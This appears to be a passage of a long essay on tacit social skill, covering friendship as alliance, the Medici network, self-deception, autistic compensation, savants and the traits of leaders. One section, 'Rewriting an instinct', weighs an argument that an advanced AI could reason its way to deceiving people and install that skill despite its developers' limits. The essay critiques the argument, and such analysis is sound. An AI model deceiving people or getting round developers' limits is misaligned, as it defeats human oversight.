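Most people do not choose their friends by anticipating betrayals, or do not think they do. The usual evolutionary explanation is that friendship is a form of exchange, in which friends do each other favours and drop those who cheat. *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* points to evidence against this explanation, above all that people in close relationships do not keep careful track of who has given what.

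*The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) proposes that friendship serves partly to assemble supporters for future conflicts. A friend's value then depends on whose side she would take. Suppose Dora has ten friends and, when two of them quarrel, backs the one she likes better. If she ranks Ann third, she will support Ann against seven of the other nine and side with the other two against her. If she ranks Ann ninth, she will support her against only one. Dora may be just as generous and amusing either way, but in the second case she is nearly useless to Ann as an ally.

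DeScioli and Kurzban derive three tactics from this logic: ranking your friends, basing the ranking on where they rank you, and keeping it to yourself. Hiding the ranking makes sense because a friend who learns that she is ninth has less reason to be loyal. Kurzban sums up the idea in Roan (2009), *You saw it on ‘Survivor’*, as "it's not what you can do for me, it's how much you like me". In three studies, people ranked their ten closest friends and estimated where they stood among each friend's other friends. These estimates predicted how people ranked their friends, even after the researchers controlled for how similar and familiar the friends were and what benefits they provided.

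The result fits the hypothesis, but other explanations fit it too. The same people gave both the rankings and the estimates, and anyone who is very fond of a friend may simply assume that the friend feels the same. Being liked is also pleasant whether or not a person expects a quarrel. As for whether the choice is tacit, participants could report both rankings when asked, so the information was available to them. But they probably would not have given DeScioli and Kurzban's reason for the choice, since people rarely say that they value a best friend as an ally in case of conflict.

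### Winning a partner and keeping him

The manager won over her undecided colleague by talking about late deliveries. She had to know what troubled him, and it would also have helped to know whose advice he took. David Krackhardt tested the value of such knowledge at a small firm, in a study published in 1990. He asked each employee who went to whom for advice and who was friends with whom across the firm, then compared the answers with what those people said about themselves. Employees who had a more accurate picture of who sought whose advice were seen as more powerful, even after he allowed for their rank and their own place in the network. He found no such link for accuracy about friendships.

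Krackhardt's explanation is that accurate knowledge of a firm's relationships gives people power. Power may also lead to more accurate knowledge, since powerful people sit in more meetings and hear more gossip. The skill he measured was not tacit, because employees demonstrated it by filling in a questionnaire, though they may not have known how they learned the answers.

Research on negotiation gives deliberation a larger role. In the 1970s, Neil Rackham and John Carlisle compared negotiators who had good track records with average ones. The skilled negotiators spent no more time preparing, but they considered more possible outcomes for each issue and thought more about where the two sides might agree. A person can do this work on paper. The comparison does not prove that the preparation caused the success, because skilled negotiators may also find it easier to think of options.

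Training experiments are better evidence of cause. In 2003, Janice Nadler, Leigh Thompson and Leaf Van Boven compared several ways of teaching students to negotiate. Students who compared worked examples, which let them identify the shared principle, reached agreements that were better for both sides than those reached by students who only practised. So did students who watched skilled negotiators on film. The film group improved most but was least able to explain what it had learned. The same skill can evidently be explicit in one person and tacit in another, depending on how each acquired it. If the manager picked up her approach by sitting in on an old boss's meetings, her inability to explain it reflects how she learned it, and a colleague could learn much the same approach from a well-chosen pair of examples.

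These exercises end when the parties sign. An alliance has to be maintained for months or years, and no comparable experiment covers that. The Arnhem chimpanzees show how an alliance can fail. In 1980 Nikkie and Yeroen's alliance broke down and Luit took back the leadership. Within weeks the two had combined again and injured Luit so badly that he died. Neither partner could safely neglect the other while Luit was there to take advantage. Among people, an alliance may also last because its members have no other allies to turn to, and the best-documented case comes from fifteenth-century Florence.

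### The Medici: a network without a designer

Florentines cultivated useful connections openly and deliberately. *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State* quotes a letter of 1409 from Donato Acciaiuoli to a friend who had a say in reducing the city's forced loans. Acciaiuoli appeals to their "intimate friendship", trusts that the friend will see "the right and proper thing" done for him, and offers to return the favour. The Medici, the family that came out on top, may have done the same thing better and on a larger scale. Machiavelli, writing almost a century later, credited Cosimo de' Medici with deep and ruthless scheming.

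Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, argue that he had no such scheme until very late. Working mainly from the historian Dale Kent's account, they recorded nine kinds of tie among 92 leading families, including marriages, trade, business partnerships, loans and friendships. They then compared the families who backed the Medici with those who backed their opponents, the oligarchs who had ruled since 1382. The median family on either side had about 21,000 florins, so wealth did not distinguish them. Both parties also contained many old patrician families, although the oligarchs had few "new men", the Florentine term for families only recently admitted to politics.

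The difference lay in how the families were connected. The oligarchs had intermarried so much that many of them had a plausible claim to lead. The Medici's supporters were tied to the Medici but hardly at all to each other. Families that had married into the Medici had marriage ties with a median of only two other families, compared with 4.5 and 6.5 for families that had married into two comparable groups of oligarchs.

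The Medici's supporters were also of two kinds. The family married patricians from other parts of the city and did business with new men in their own. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within their home quarter, compared with 59 per cent of their economic ties. For the most prestigious oligarch families, the figures were 36 and 31 per cent. The patricians and the new men despised each other and rarely met, so they could not easily combine against the Medici.

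This structure helped the Medici in September 1434. The oligarchs had exiled Cosimo, but after elections went against them, their leader Rinaldo Albizzi told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some came. They looked around, consulted one another, and began to leave while he was still trying to fetch the rest. The Medici's supporters assembled at once to defend the government, even though Cosimo was in Venice. Cosimo came home in triumph without a battle, and his family dominated Florence for three centuries.

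A strategist who wanted to build such a party could hardly have drawn it better. On Padgett and Ansell's account, the oligarchs built it for him by accident:

- In 1378 the city's wool workers rose in revolt and briefly took power. Some patrician families, including the Medici, sided with them or with the guild regime that followed.
- After the oligarchs regained control in 1382, they refused to marry those families, and they married into wavering families in the Medici's neighbourhood to keep them loyal. The Medici had to look for spouses elsewhere, among other isolated patricians.
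- The Medici escaped complete exclusion partly because the head of the family talked down a crowd that wanted him to lead a rising in 1393. By the 1420s some oligarchs were marrying them again, which left them as the only major family with ties on both sides.
- Wars between 1424 and 1433 brought ruinous taxes. New men looked for patrician protectors, and the oligarchs' own network held them to a common front against such appeals. The Medici were free to respond, so the new men of their quarter became theirs.

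The first evidence that the Medici were manipulating elections together dates from 1427, when most of their network already existed. They learned quickly after that, and all four of their recorded marriages between 1430 and 1434 were into a quarter that their opponents had neglected.

Cosimo's manner suited his position. He rarely spoke in public and never held high office for long. He heard people's requests politely and promised little more than to look into them. Padgett and Ansell call this "robust action", which means acting in ways that different people can each interpret as serving their own interests. This keeps one's options open while opponents commit themselves. New men could think of Cosimo as their champion, while patricians could tell each other that he was only using the new men temporarily. The two groups did not discuss this with each other, so neither learned which view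 was right, and Cosimo himself may not have decided between them.

The argument against a long-standing master plan is persuasive for the marriages, because the ostracism that shaped them began before Cosimo was born in 1389. It is weaker for Cosimo's own thinking, because a man who concealed his intentions from his own household would leave little evidence of any plan he had. Padgett and Ansell themselves describe the separation of the two groups as partly "conscious", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply happened to the family. The data may also exaggerate how closely the network resembled a wheel with the Medici at its hub. Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, and opponents from lists of exiles, so a supporter who dealt only with another supporter was easy to miss.

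Even with those doubts, the case undermines an assumption that both sides of the debate about tacit skill tend to make, that the owner of a successful network built it, whether by instinct or by calculation. Much of Cosimo's advantage may have come instead from who was willing to marry whom. Padgett and Ansell stress that no Florentine could see the whole network as a modern researcher can in a diagram. Families made shrewd, deliberate choices about one marriage or loan at a time, and the pattern resulted from all their choices together. On this reading, Cosimo's skill was to notice what he had and not to spoil it by giving orders.

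The manager may have been lucky in the same way. If her undecided colleague had quarrelled with the plan's opponents a year earlier, he might already have been looking for a reason to join her when she mentioned deliveries.

### Motives hidden from the strategist

She says that talking about deliveries seemed natural. On a more suspicious view, she was after his vote all along and hid this from herself. In the 1970s the biologist Robert Trivers suggested why people might hide their motives from themselves. If people benefit from deceiving others, they also benefit from detecting deceit, and a deceiver who knows what he is doing may give himself away. Natural selection could then favour keeping some motives out of consciousness. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson extend the idea to much of social life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people pursue status and allies through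 conversation, charity and politics while sincerely giving nobler reasons, and they compare the conscious mind to a press secretary who explains decisions without having been present when they were made.

If this is right, alliance-building is tacit for an unusual reason: explaining it would spoil the effect. The manager could easily say that she is asking about someone's deliveries because she needs their vote, but saying so would be a bad way to start the conversation. An expert taster, by contrast, cannot explain her judgement because flavour is hard to put into words.

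Bond and DePaulo found that people are poor at spotting lies. This weakens Trivers's premise about detection, because there may be little detection for self-deception to prevent. People who deal with each other for years, such as members of a committee or a hunting band, can also compare words with deeds. They can then detect a schemer from what he did, even if he believes his own story.

The larger difficulty is that almost any answer can seem to confirm the theory. An observer can call the manager's motive strategic if she admits that she wanted the vote, and strategic but hidden if she denies it. To learn more, the observer has to watch what she does when sympathy and strategy would lead her to act differently. She might sympathise with the delivery troubles of colleagues who have no vote, or she might lose interest in delivery troubles on Friday. Losing interest then would suggest that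 the vote had mattered, but her denial would still have three possible explanations. She could be lying to the questioner. She could have learned from experience that asking about people's problems goes well, and have formed a habit that involves no hidden motive. Or she could be deceiving herself in Trivers's sense, which requires that the self-deception exists because it helps her persuade others.

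Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested that last requirement in a 2019 experiment. Participants took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more confident of their own results, even when the researchers paid them for an accurate private estimate, so they were not just bluffing. Higher confidence also made people more persuasive. This is good evidence that a reason to persuade can change what people believe about their abilities. It does not show that people can be unaware of their motives, such as why they are being kind to a colleague. Researchers cannot check a reported motive against an answer sheet, and nobody has found an equally good way to pay people for reporting one truthfully.

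## People who work out social rules deliberately

Some people need to work out explicitly how to read others. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication, and many autistic adults report that they learned to get on with people by watching them closely and drawing up rules. This works to a considerable extent, which would not be possible if social skill had to be tacit. However, the evidence that it works is stronger than the evidence that these people use a different mental process from everyone else.

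### Answering a question and watching a film

*Mindblind eyes* (Senju, Southgate and colleagues, 2009) compared 19 adults who had Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then given to autistic people with fluent language, with 17 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. The participants first took two standard false-belief tests, much like the one about Maxi's chocolate, and everyone in the Asperger group passed both. The two groups were also about equally good at explaining why characters in short stories behaved as they did.

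Then they all watched the film that Southgate had used with two-year-olds, and nobody asked them anything about it. A puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes while an actor watches from behind a screen. Two windows in the screen light up, a chime sounds, and she reaches through the window above the box that holds the ball to get it. In the last scene she turns away, and the puppet moves the ball to the other box and then takes it away. When the windows light up again, a viewer who has kept track of her mistaken belief should look at the window above the box where she thinks the ball is.

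Senju and colleagues scored each viewer from −1 (looked only at the wrong window) to 1 (looked only at the right one). The non-autistic adults averaged 0.42, so about 71 per cent of their looking at the windows went to the right one. The Asperger group averaged almost exactly zero, an even split. Senju and colleagues concluded that these adults did not spontaneously track what the actor believed and had learned another way to answer questions about beliefs. On the two-system account of theory of mind, they would have the slow system without the fast one.

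There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Each person saw the crucial scene only once. The groups also did not clearly differ in where they looked first. Of the 17 non-autistic adults, 13 looked first at the correct window, compared with 8 of the 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers have also had difficulty repeating the toddler result with this film.

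Wu, Lim and colleagues ran a better version with 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* (2024). They showed many scenes instead of one and added scenes in which the actor's belief was true. The table gives the average looking scores on the same scale.

| The actor's belief | Non-autistic | Autistic |
|---|---|---|
| **True: the ball is back where she last saw it** | 0.32 | 0.14 |
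| **True: she saw the ball move** | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| **False: the ball has gone** | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| **False: the ball is in the other box** | −0.10 | −0.06 |

When the ball had gone, the non-autistic group looked towards the right window more than chance would predict, and the autistic group did not. Showing that the groups differ requires comparing them directly, and given how much individuals varied, a gap of 0.12 between groups of this size would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Wu and colleagues combined that scene with its matching true-belief scene (the first row) and found a group difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The difference did not depend on whether the belief was true or false. So if the autistic adults do look less at the right window, the cause may not be a specific difficulty with false beliefs.

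The bottom row shows that when the ball was still in the other box, non-autistic adults did not look where the actor would search either. This counts against the view that most people track beliefs effortlessly. Wu and colleagues suggest that viewers have to suppress their own knowledge of where the ball is, which takes effort.

Children who don't make the spontaneous look also seem able to develop socially in the ordinary way. Gliga, Senju and colleagues (2013), in *Spontaneous Belief Attribution in Younger Siblings of Children on the Autism Spectrum*, found that three-year-olds with an autistic older sibling differed from other children on this kind of task, whether or not they turned out to be autistic themselves.

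The finding that autistic adults do well on explicit questions is much more solid. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the autistic group scored 13.3 out of 16 on a demanding set of stories about people's motives, and the non-autistic group scored 13.6. The two groups also took about as long, at 29 and 27 seconds a story. If the autistic adults were using an indirect, laborious method, it did not slow them down much. The main evidence for such a method comes from what people report about themselves.

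### Rules for ordinary conversation

Compensation means using an unusual method to produce ordinary social behaviour. Researchers distinguish it from masking, which means hiding behaviour that would attract attention, and often call the two together camouflaging. *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who can't tell jokes from lies. She could mask this by laughing when others laugh, or compensate with a rule: if somebody says something that isn't literally true and is laughing, it is probably a joke, and if they aren't laughing, it is probably a lie. The rule would usually work, but it would fail with a colleague who has a deadpan sense of humour.

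*Putting on My Best Normal* (Hull, Petrides and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 92 adults diagnosed with autism, all but six of whom had camouflaged it. Some made themselves look at people's eyes, or near them. Others prepared anecdotes and questions before meeting someone, partly because most people enjoy questions about themselves and will then do most of the talking. Several had copied phrases and gestures from television.

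Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), in *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, asked 136 adults about their strategies for social situations. Fifty-eight had an autism diagnosis, 19 had no diagnosis but considered themselves autistic, and the other 59 reported social difficulties without identifying as autistic. Diagnosed and undiagnosed participants used similar strategies. The researchers call a strategy shallow if it produces the right behaviour without much understanding, such as laughing whenever a speaker's tone signals a joke. Deep strategies aim at understanding. For example, some participants combined a gesture, a facial expression and the context to infer what a person was thinking, and remembered the pattern for later use.

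People do some of this without explicit reasoning. *Consolidating a framework of autistic camouflaging strategies* (Nel, Spedding and Malcolm-Smith, 2025) reviewed 28 articles and identified imitation as a key way strategies develop. A person can imitate a popular classmate without knowing what makes her popular. Some of the people Hull and colleagues surveyed also camouflaged without choosing to, and wished they could stop when they needed a doctor to see their difficulties.

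Surveys can't show whether people behave well despite a real difficulty or only feel that they do. Livingston, Colvert and colleagues measured theory of mind and social behaviour in 136 adolescents who were autistic or had closely related traits. To test theory of mind, they showed the adolescents animations in which one triangle tries to influence another's state of mind, and asked what was going on. A trained examiner spent time alone with each adolescent to rate their social behaviour. The table shows how many adolescents fell into each group.

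| | Better social behaviour | Worse social behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Good theory of mind** | 34 | 20 |
| **Poor theory of mind** | 42 | 40 |

The 42 adolescents who behaved well despite a poor theory of mind look like compensators. Compared with the 40 who were below average on both measures, they had higher verbal IQs (93 against 84) and did better on tests of planning and self-control. They also reported more anxiety, which their parents mostly had not noticed. Among the adolescents with a good theory of mind, those with better and worse behaviour did not differ in these ways. This pattern would be expected if some of the 42 were using general reasoning to make up for what they missed. The study can't establish that, because talking to people more successfully might improve a child's verbal IQ.

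The 20 people in the top right corner could explain what the triangles were doing but came across poorly with a live examiner. Overall, 63 per cent of those with a good theory of mind were in the better-behaved half, compared with 51 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. As Thorndike's definition suggests, people can understand others without being skilled at dealing with them.

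A person can also find a good rule about behaviour without understanding the people it describes. Scientific American's *Autistic Savants* retells a psychologist's account of a woman with Asperger syndrome who studied the queues at cash machines. She noticed that people leave a gap in front of them, and that the gap is much larger when a man stands behind a woman. So she looked for the woman nearest the front with a man behind her, stepped in between them, and could not understand why the people behind got so angry.

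Her observation was shrewd, and most people who queue every week have never made it. From it she could tell where she would fit, but not that people regard a place in a queue as theirs. She might have learned that by observation too, since she could see people's anger as easily as a gap in the queue, or by asking herself what the man thought he was waiting for. Her mistake shows the danger of acting on one good rule without knowing another, but it isn't evidence that explicit rules can't cover the case.

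### Where compensation breaks down

In the 2019 survey, 38 per cent of people called their strategies extremely successful and 56 per cent called them somewhat successful. These figures probably overstate how well the strategies worked, because people judged their own success and the survey recruited volunteers with an interest in the subject. In the study by Hull and colleagues, about a quarter of those who had camouflaged reported that it had failed or had not achieved what they wanted.

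About two thirds of the people Livingston and colleagues surveyed in 2019 said their strategies worked only up to a point. One man in his late twenties, who considered himself autistic but had no diagnosis, thought he could make "all the right choices" if he could choose "offline", with time to reflect, but found real situations much harder. Others had trouble when a conversation took an unexpected turn, the room was noisy, or they were tired.

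Groups were harder than conversations with one person, which makes sense if someone is working things out step by step. In a doctor's surgery, the patient has only one person to watch, and the doctor asks most of the questions. A table of five people contains ten pairs, any of which may be flirting or quarrelling, and the subject may change before a slow reasoner has worked out what the last remark meant. Someone like this on the manager's committee might learn little during Monday's chat in the corridor, but work out at home that evening that the friendly colleague would vote no.

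Exhaustion was the most consistent drawback in the survey by Hull and colleagues. Many people needed time alone afterwards to recover. Some felt that friends knew only the character they were playing, and some had struggled to get a diagnosis or help at work because they seemed to be coping. For *Camouflaging in an everyday social context*, Cook, Crane and colleagues (2021) filmed 17 autistic adults talking to a stranger and then went through the recording with them, so that they didn't have to rely on distant memories. These participants also described tiredness and anxiety.

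Experiences vary, however. In the 2019 survey, 56 per cent of diagnosed participants found their strategies tiring, but 44 per cent of those who had no diagnosis and did not consider themselves autistic found theirs energising. In the survey by Hull and colleagues, a minority felt satisfied or relieved afterwards.

Many participants in the 2019 survey associated compensation with anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts. Cage and Troxell-Whitman's *Understanding the Reasons, Contexts and Costs of Camouflaging for Autistic Adults* (2019) found poorer mental health both in people who camouflaged heavily everywhere and in people who camouflaged in some settings but not others. The study was correlational. Camouflaging may worsen mental health, but anxious people may also have more reason to camouflage, and bullying could cause both.

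### Rewriting an instinct

These findings bear on an argument about AI. Some people hope that a system could be superb at engineering but too poor at understanding people to deceive them. They cite autistic mathematicians as evidence that the two abilities can come apart. A reply to them runs:

1. Someone with strong general reasoning can work out how other people think, and how to deceive them, without good social instincts.
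2. People cannot rewrite their own instincts, so what they understand explicitly carries over poorly into practice.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI would have more access than people do to its own automatic processes.
4. It would also be better than people at working out social rules.
5. So even if its developers had held back its social learning, it could solve the problem by general reasoning and then install the result as an instinct.

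The human evidence supports the first premise as it applies to understanding other people. Many autistic adults reason about beliefs and motives as well as other adults do when given a question to answer. But the tests involve explaining behaviour, and explaining a deception is easier than maintaining one through hours of questioning.

The second premise is about half right. Nobody in these studies could acquire a feel for small talk just by deciding to, and participants described the slowness and fatigue one would expect from people who have to think through what others do by habit. But some of those surveyed in 2019 said that complex strategies became "second nature" with time, much as pilots start with rules and eventually fly without thinking about them. So people can change some of their social habits, but only slowly and through practice.

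Nobody knows how far that process goes. A good test would be to have people who have compensated for decades judge others while holding a number in mind. If their accuracy fell no more than other people's, their rules would have become automatic. Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, recommended measuring speed and the effect of a second task because a good score can conceal how much effort went into it.

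The argument often comes with a guess about why people's social instincts differ. When a remark makes somebody smile, most people's brains strengthen the thinking that produced it, and thousands of such moments add up to a social instinct. In autistic people this signal might be weaker. That could be true even of someone who badly wants friends, as many of the people surveyed do, because a person can enjoy a smile without their brain learning much from it. None of these studies tested this guess, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

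Studies of people suggest two things about the conclusion, though they cannot support the third and fourth premises, which are about machines. First, if the man who wanted to choose offline is right about himself, he mainly lacks time. An AI that could do an hour's worth of his thinking between two remarks might not need to install rules as instincts. The second point is less favourable to the argument: installing a rule makes it faster but no more correct. If the woman at the cash machine had been able to turn her rule into an instinct, she would have jumped queues more smoothly but made people just as angry. An AI would need to observe how people react to its behaviour and recognise when a reaction shows that a rule is missing.

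### The double empathy objection

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that autistic people lack something others have. He argues that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, the failure is mutual, because they experience the world differently and neither can easily imagine the other's experience. He calls this the double empathy problem. As *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* explains, non-autistic people rarely have such trouble with each other, so they tend to blame the autistic person when it arises.

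If Milton is right, autistic people should do well with each other. In one experiment, people passed information along a chain, each telling the next. *Do you feel me?* reports that more of the information survived in all-autistic and all-non-autistic chains than in mixed ones. People in mixed chains also felt less rapport. The design magnifies small differences. If each person passes on 90 per cent of what she hears, 43 per cent is left after eight retellings, but at 85 per cent only 27 per cent is left. One forgetful person can also ruin a whole chain, so the result needs to be confirmed with many chains.

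Signs of friendliness may also differ. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs get on better when they look at each other more and make more small noises of agreement, while autistic pairs get on better with less of both. An autistic person who learns to hold eye contact has then learned a custom of non-autistic people. Compensation would be tiring partly for the same reason that speaking a foreign language is tiring, even for fluent speakers, so the effort would be weaker evidence that explicit reasoning is a poor basis for social skill. Autistic people who are at ease with each other presumably have a tacit social skill of their own.

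Other findings fit Milton's account less well. *Do you feel me?* reports that non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, as Milton would predict, but autistic people were equally poor at recognising emotions in the autistic faces. In *Camouflaging in Autistic Adults is Modulated by Autistic and Neurotypical Characteristics*, autistic people camouflaged more towards partners with autistic characteristics, possibly because they were keener to get on with them. A clash between two styles also doesn't easily explain why some adolescents misread a pair of triangles.

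Social difficulty can be partly mutual and partly individual, in proportions that differ from person to person. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* collects and disputes researchers' statements that problems with theory of mind are universal in autism. The figures from Livingston, Colvert and colleagues also suggest that these problems are not universal, since 54 of their 136 adolescents did better on the triangles than the typical non-autistic adolescent. Most of these studies left out people with little speech or an intellectual disability, who may have no use for rules about small talk.

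Milton's objection changes what the comparison implies for a machine. Two autistic friends can drop the customs that neither of them likes, but an AI that works among people would always be dealing with minds of a different kind from its own. It would have to learn people's customs, or people would have to get used to its own.

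## The savant comparison

The woman who jumped the queue at the cash machine had noticed something most people miss, but she had little idea what the queue meant to the people in it. Savants are uneven in a much more extreme way, with one outstanding ability and much weaker abilities elsewhere. Writers on social skill and on AI bring them up to make four points. Some compare socially gifted people to savants because neither can explain what they do. Others suggest that a gift for people may come with weakness at other things. Savants and other extraordinary performers also feature in arguments about how far a single skill can go, and a few philosophers think AI systems are a kind of savant.

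### How savants name the day

"Savant syndrome" is not a formal diagnosis. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, it does not appear in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric disorders, and many autistic people object to the term because it has encouraged a stereotype of them. Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* estimates that one autistic person in ten has a savant skill and that about half of documented savants are autistic. Most savants have an IQ between 40 and 70. Their skills usually involve music, drawing, arithmetic or calendars, all of which have a good deal of structure. Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books but could barely understand a proverb and needed help getting dressed.

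Calendar calculators can name the day of the week for almost any date within decades of the present, and usually cannot say how. The calendar is regular enough to make this easier than it looks. Suppose someone remembers only that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday:

- March and November start on the same weekday every year, so 1 November was a Sunday too.
- Adding a week changes nothing, so 8 November was also a Sunday, and 11 November was a Wednesday.
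- A date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between, so 11 November 2016 was a Friday.
- The calendar repeats every 28 years, with a few exceptions, so 11 November 1988 was a Friday as well.

People without savant syndrome can learn to do this. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* mentions two distinguished mathematicians, A. C. Aitken and John Conway, who did.

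*Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study of how savants name the weekday for a given date. Anna Dubischar-Krivec and her colleagues compared three autistic calendar savants with three non-autistic calendar calculators they had found through a Swiss television show. Participants judged whether statements such as "6 November 1974 was a Thursday" were true. The savants were faster and more accurate for dates in the current month and the past fifty years, but no better for dates in the next fifty. The researchers inferred that the savants remembered past dates and calculated future ones, while the non-autistic participants calculated both.

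Other explanations are possible. A person who has spent years looking at old calendars has also had more practice at calculating past dates. The researchers thought the savants' average of less than three seconds for dates in the current month was too fast for calculation, but a practised person would need only one of the steps above. The savants also did no better than the others on standard memory tests. With three people in each group, one unusual participant could have changed the result.

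Other evidence suggests that savants use the calendar's regularities. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reports that they name the weekday of 1 November faster after a question about 1 March than after one about 1 September. March and November start on the same weekday in any given year, so savants seem to use that link, although repeating an answer may also be quicker.

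The same work tested how easily beginners can learn the skill. Fifty-eight adults, including 13 autistic people with savant skills in other areas, took an online course of about 35 minutes that explained three rules for dates in 2015. They then named the weekday for 40 dates. The non-autistic adults got about 77 per cent right, compared with 14 per cent expected from guessing. The savants did about as well but were slower, taking 18 seconds on the harder questions while the non-autistic adults took 12. So most people can learn a small part of this skill from explicit instructions in about half an hour, even though the people who are best at it cannot explain it.

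### Skill without explanation

The comparison with socially gifted people is fair in one respect, because a calendar savant, like the manager, can perform well without being able to say how. Scientific American attributes savant skills to implicit learning, the process that Reber studied with strings of letters. On this view, someone who is fascinated by calendars absorbs their regularities over many hours.

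Jonathan Sloboda and his colleagues studied a musical savant, NP, who fits this account. NP had a verbal IQ of 62 and hardly spoke. After hearing an unfamiliar piece by Bartók no more than four times, he played it back almost perfectly, while a professional pianist of similar age and experience played only the first eight bars well. The researchers then tried a piece that had fewer notes and was not in any key. NP kept making mistakes, became distressed and refused to go on, and the pianist did better. NP evidently relied on knowing how music in a key usually goes. A manager who had spent twenty years in one firm might rely in the same way on knowing how its people usually behave, and struggle in a firm with different habits.

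This resemblance doesn't make socially gifted people much like savants. As Polanyi's example of recognising a face suggests, everyone, savant or not, can do things they can't explain. Savants and socially gifted people may also fail to explain their methods for different reasons. NP said almost nothing about anything, so we can learn little from his silence about whether anyone could put his method into words. The manager, by contrast, talks fluently but still cannot say what she noticed.

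Some savants can explain what they do. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, an autistic man who volunteered that he does arithmetic by treating numbers as seconds. To add 1,728 and 2,932, he turns them into 28 minutes 48 seconds and 48 minutes 52 seconds. Together these make 1 hour 17 minutes 40 seconds, or 4,660 seconds.

Calendars are also much easier to learn from than people, because a date falls on the same day of the week whoever asks, and anyone can check the answer. A colleague can change his mind, perhaps because he has noticed someone trying to guess his vote.

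### Gifted with people, weak elsewhere

In *The Symmetry of Savantism* (2009), the sociologist Christopher Badcock suggests that savants might have a social counterpart. He distinguishes "mentalistic" thinking, about people's minds, from "mechanistic" thinking, about objects, and regards autism and psychosis as mirror images. Some autistic people have extraordinary mechanistic skills and weak mentalistic ones, so he reasons that there should also be "psychotic savants" with the opposite profile. He expects to find them in evangelism, law, advertising and fraud, and thinks doctors have not diagnosed them because people with superb social skills do not end up in clinics.

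Badcock bases this prediction on a theory and offers no tests of anyone to support it. His explanation of why such people escape notice also makes it easy to excuse a lack of cases. He gives Sigmund Freud as an example and cites Freud's belief in telepathy, among other things. But a person can hold a false belief without being bad at mechanistic thinking, and Freud began his career in anatomical research.

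Social ability and IQ are only weakly related, which is enough to explain some unevenness between them. But "savant" usually implies something closer to an IQ below 70 alongside exceptional skill. At the corrected correlation of 0.27, only about one in 240 people who are two standard deviations above average at reading others would have an IQ that low.

The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton argues that intelligence itself makes people worse at dealing with others. According to his editorial *Clever sillies* (2009), humans evolved instincts that usually give the right answer to social problems. Very intelligent people tend to analyse everything in the abstract, so they override these instincts and arrive at ideas that are original but foolish.

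The studies of ordinary samples found a small positive correlation between IQ and skill with people, whereas Charlton's view predicts that this skill declines as IQ rises, at least near the top of the range. Ma-Kellams and Lerner's results also slightly favoured careful thought over instinct. Charlton could reply that these studies included few people of exceptional intelligence. But his main example of cleverness gone wrong is "political correctness", and a professor with foolish politics may still be good at calming an angry student.

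Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which a small piece of chromosome 7 is missing, comes closest to a real example of a social savant. Most people with it have an intellectual disability and find spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks, especially hard. They also tend to be strikingly friendly, to approach strangers without hesitation and to talk better than their other abilities would suggest, so they can seem gifted with people at a first meeting. Although their sociability is far ahead of their other abilities, their social understanding is not. They often misjudge what others want, do poorly on questions about false beliefs, and have trouble keeping friends.

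One condition cannot prove that social savants do not exist, but it shows how an observer could mistake someone for one. A person's warmth is obvious within minutes, while their poor judgement about people may take months to notice.

### Politicians, executives and top earners

If people could become leaders through social skill, with little other ability, many leaders would do badly on intelligence tests. Sweden has unusually good evidence on this because for decades it tested nearly all its young men for military service. They took a written test of cognitive ability, scored from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential based on qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability.

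*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these scores to the men's later careers. The table gives averages for men born between 1951 and 1980, though the figures for the general population cover slightly different years.

| | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| **General population** | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| **Municipal councillors** | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| **Mayors** | 6.2 | 6.4 |
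| **Members of parliament** | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| **Chief executives, 10–24 employees** | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| **Chief executives, 250 or more employees** | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **Lawyers and judges** | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| **Doctors** | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| **Academic economists** | 7.0 | 5.9 |

A point on the cognitive scale is about half a standard deviation, so the members of parliament had an average IQ of roughly 110. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also scored higher than their own siblings. That gap was 70 per cent as large as the gap between the politicians and the population.

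The politicians and executives were above average on both cognitive ability and leadership, which is the opposite of a savant's profile. The economists look a little more like Charlton's clever sillies, but even their leadership score was above the general average. The doctors had the highest cognitive scores and scored about as high on leadership as the mayors.

But the interview did not directly test how well the men read or handled people. The psychologists also saw each man's cognitive score beforehand, which may have led them to rate clever men more highly. If cognitive scores vary as much among members of parliament as in the population, about a quarter of the members score below the national average even though the group's average is above it, and a few could score far below it.

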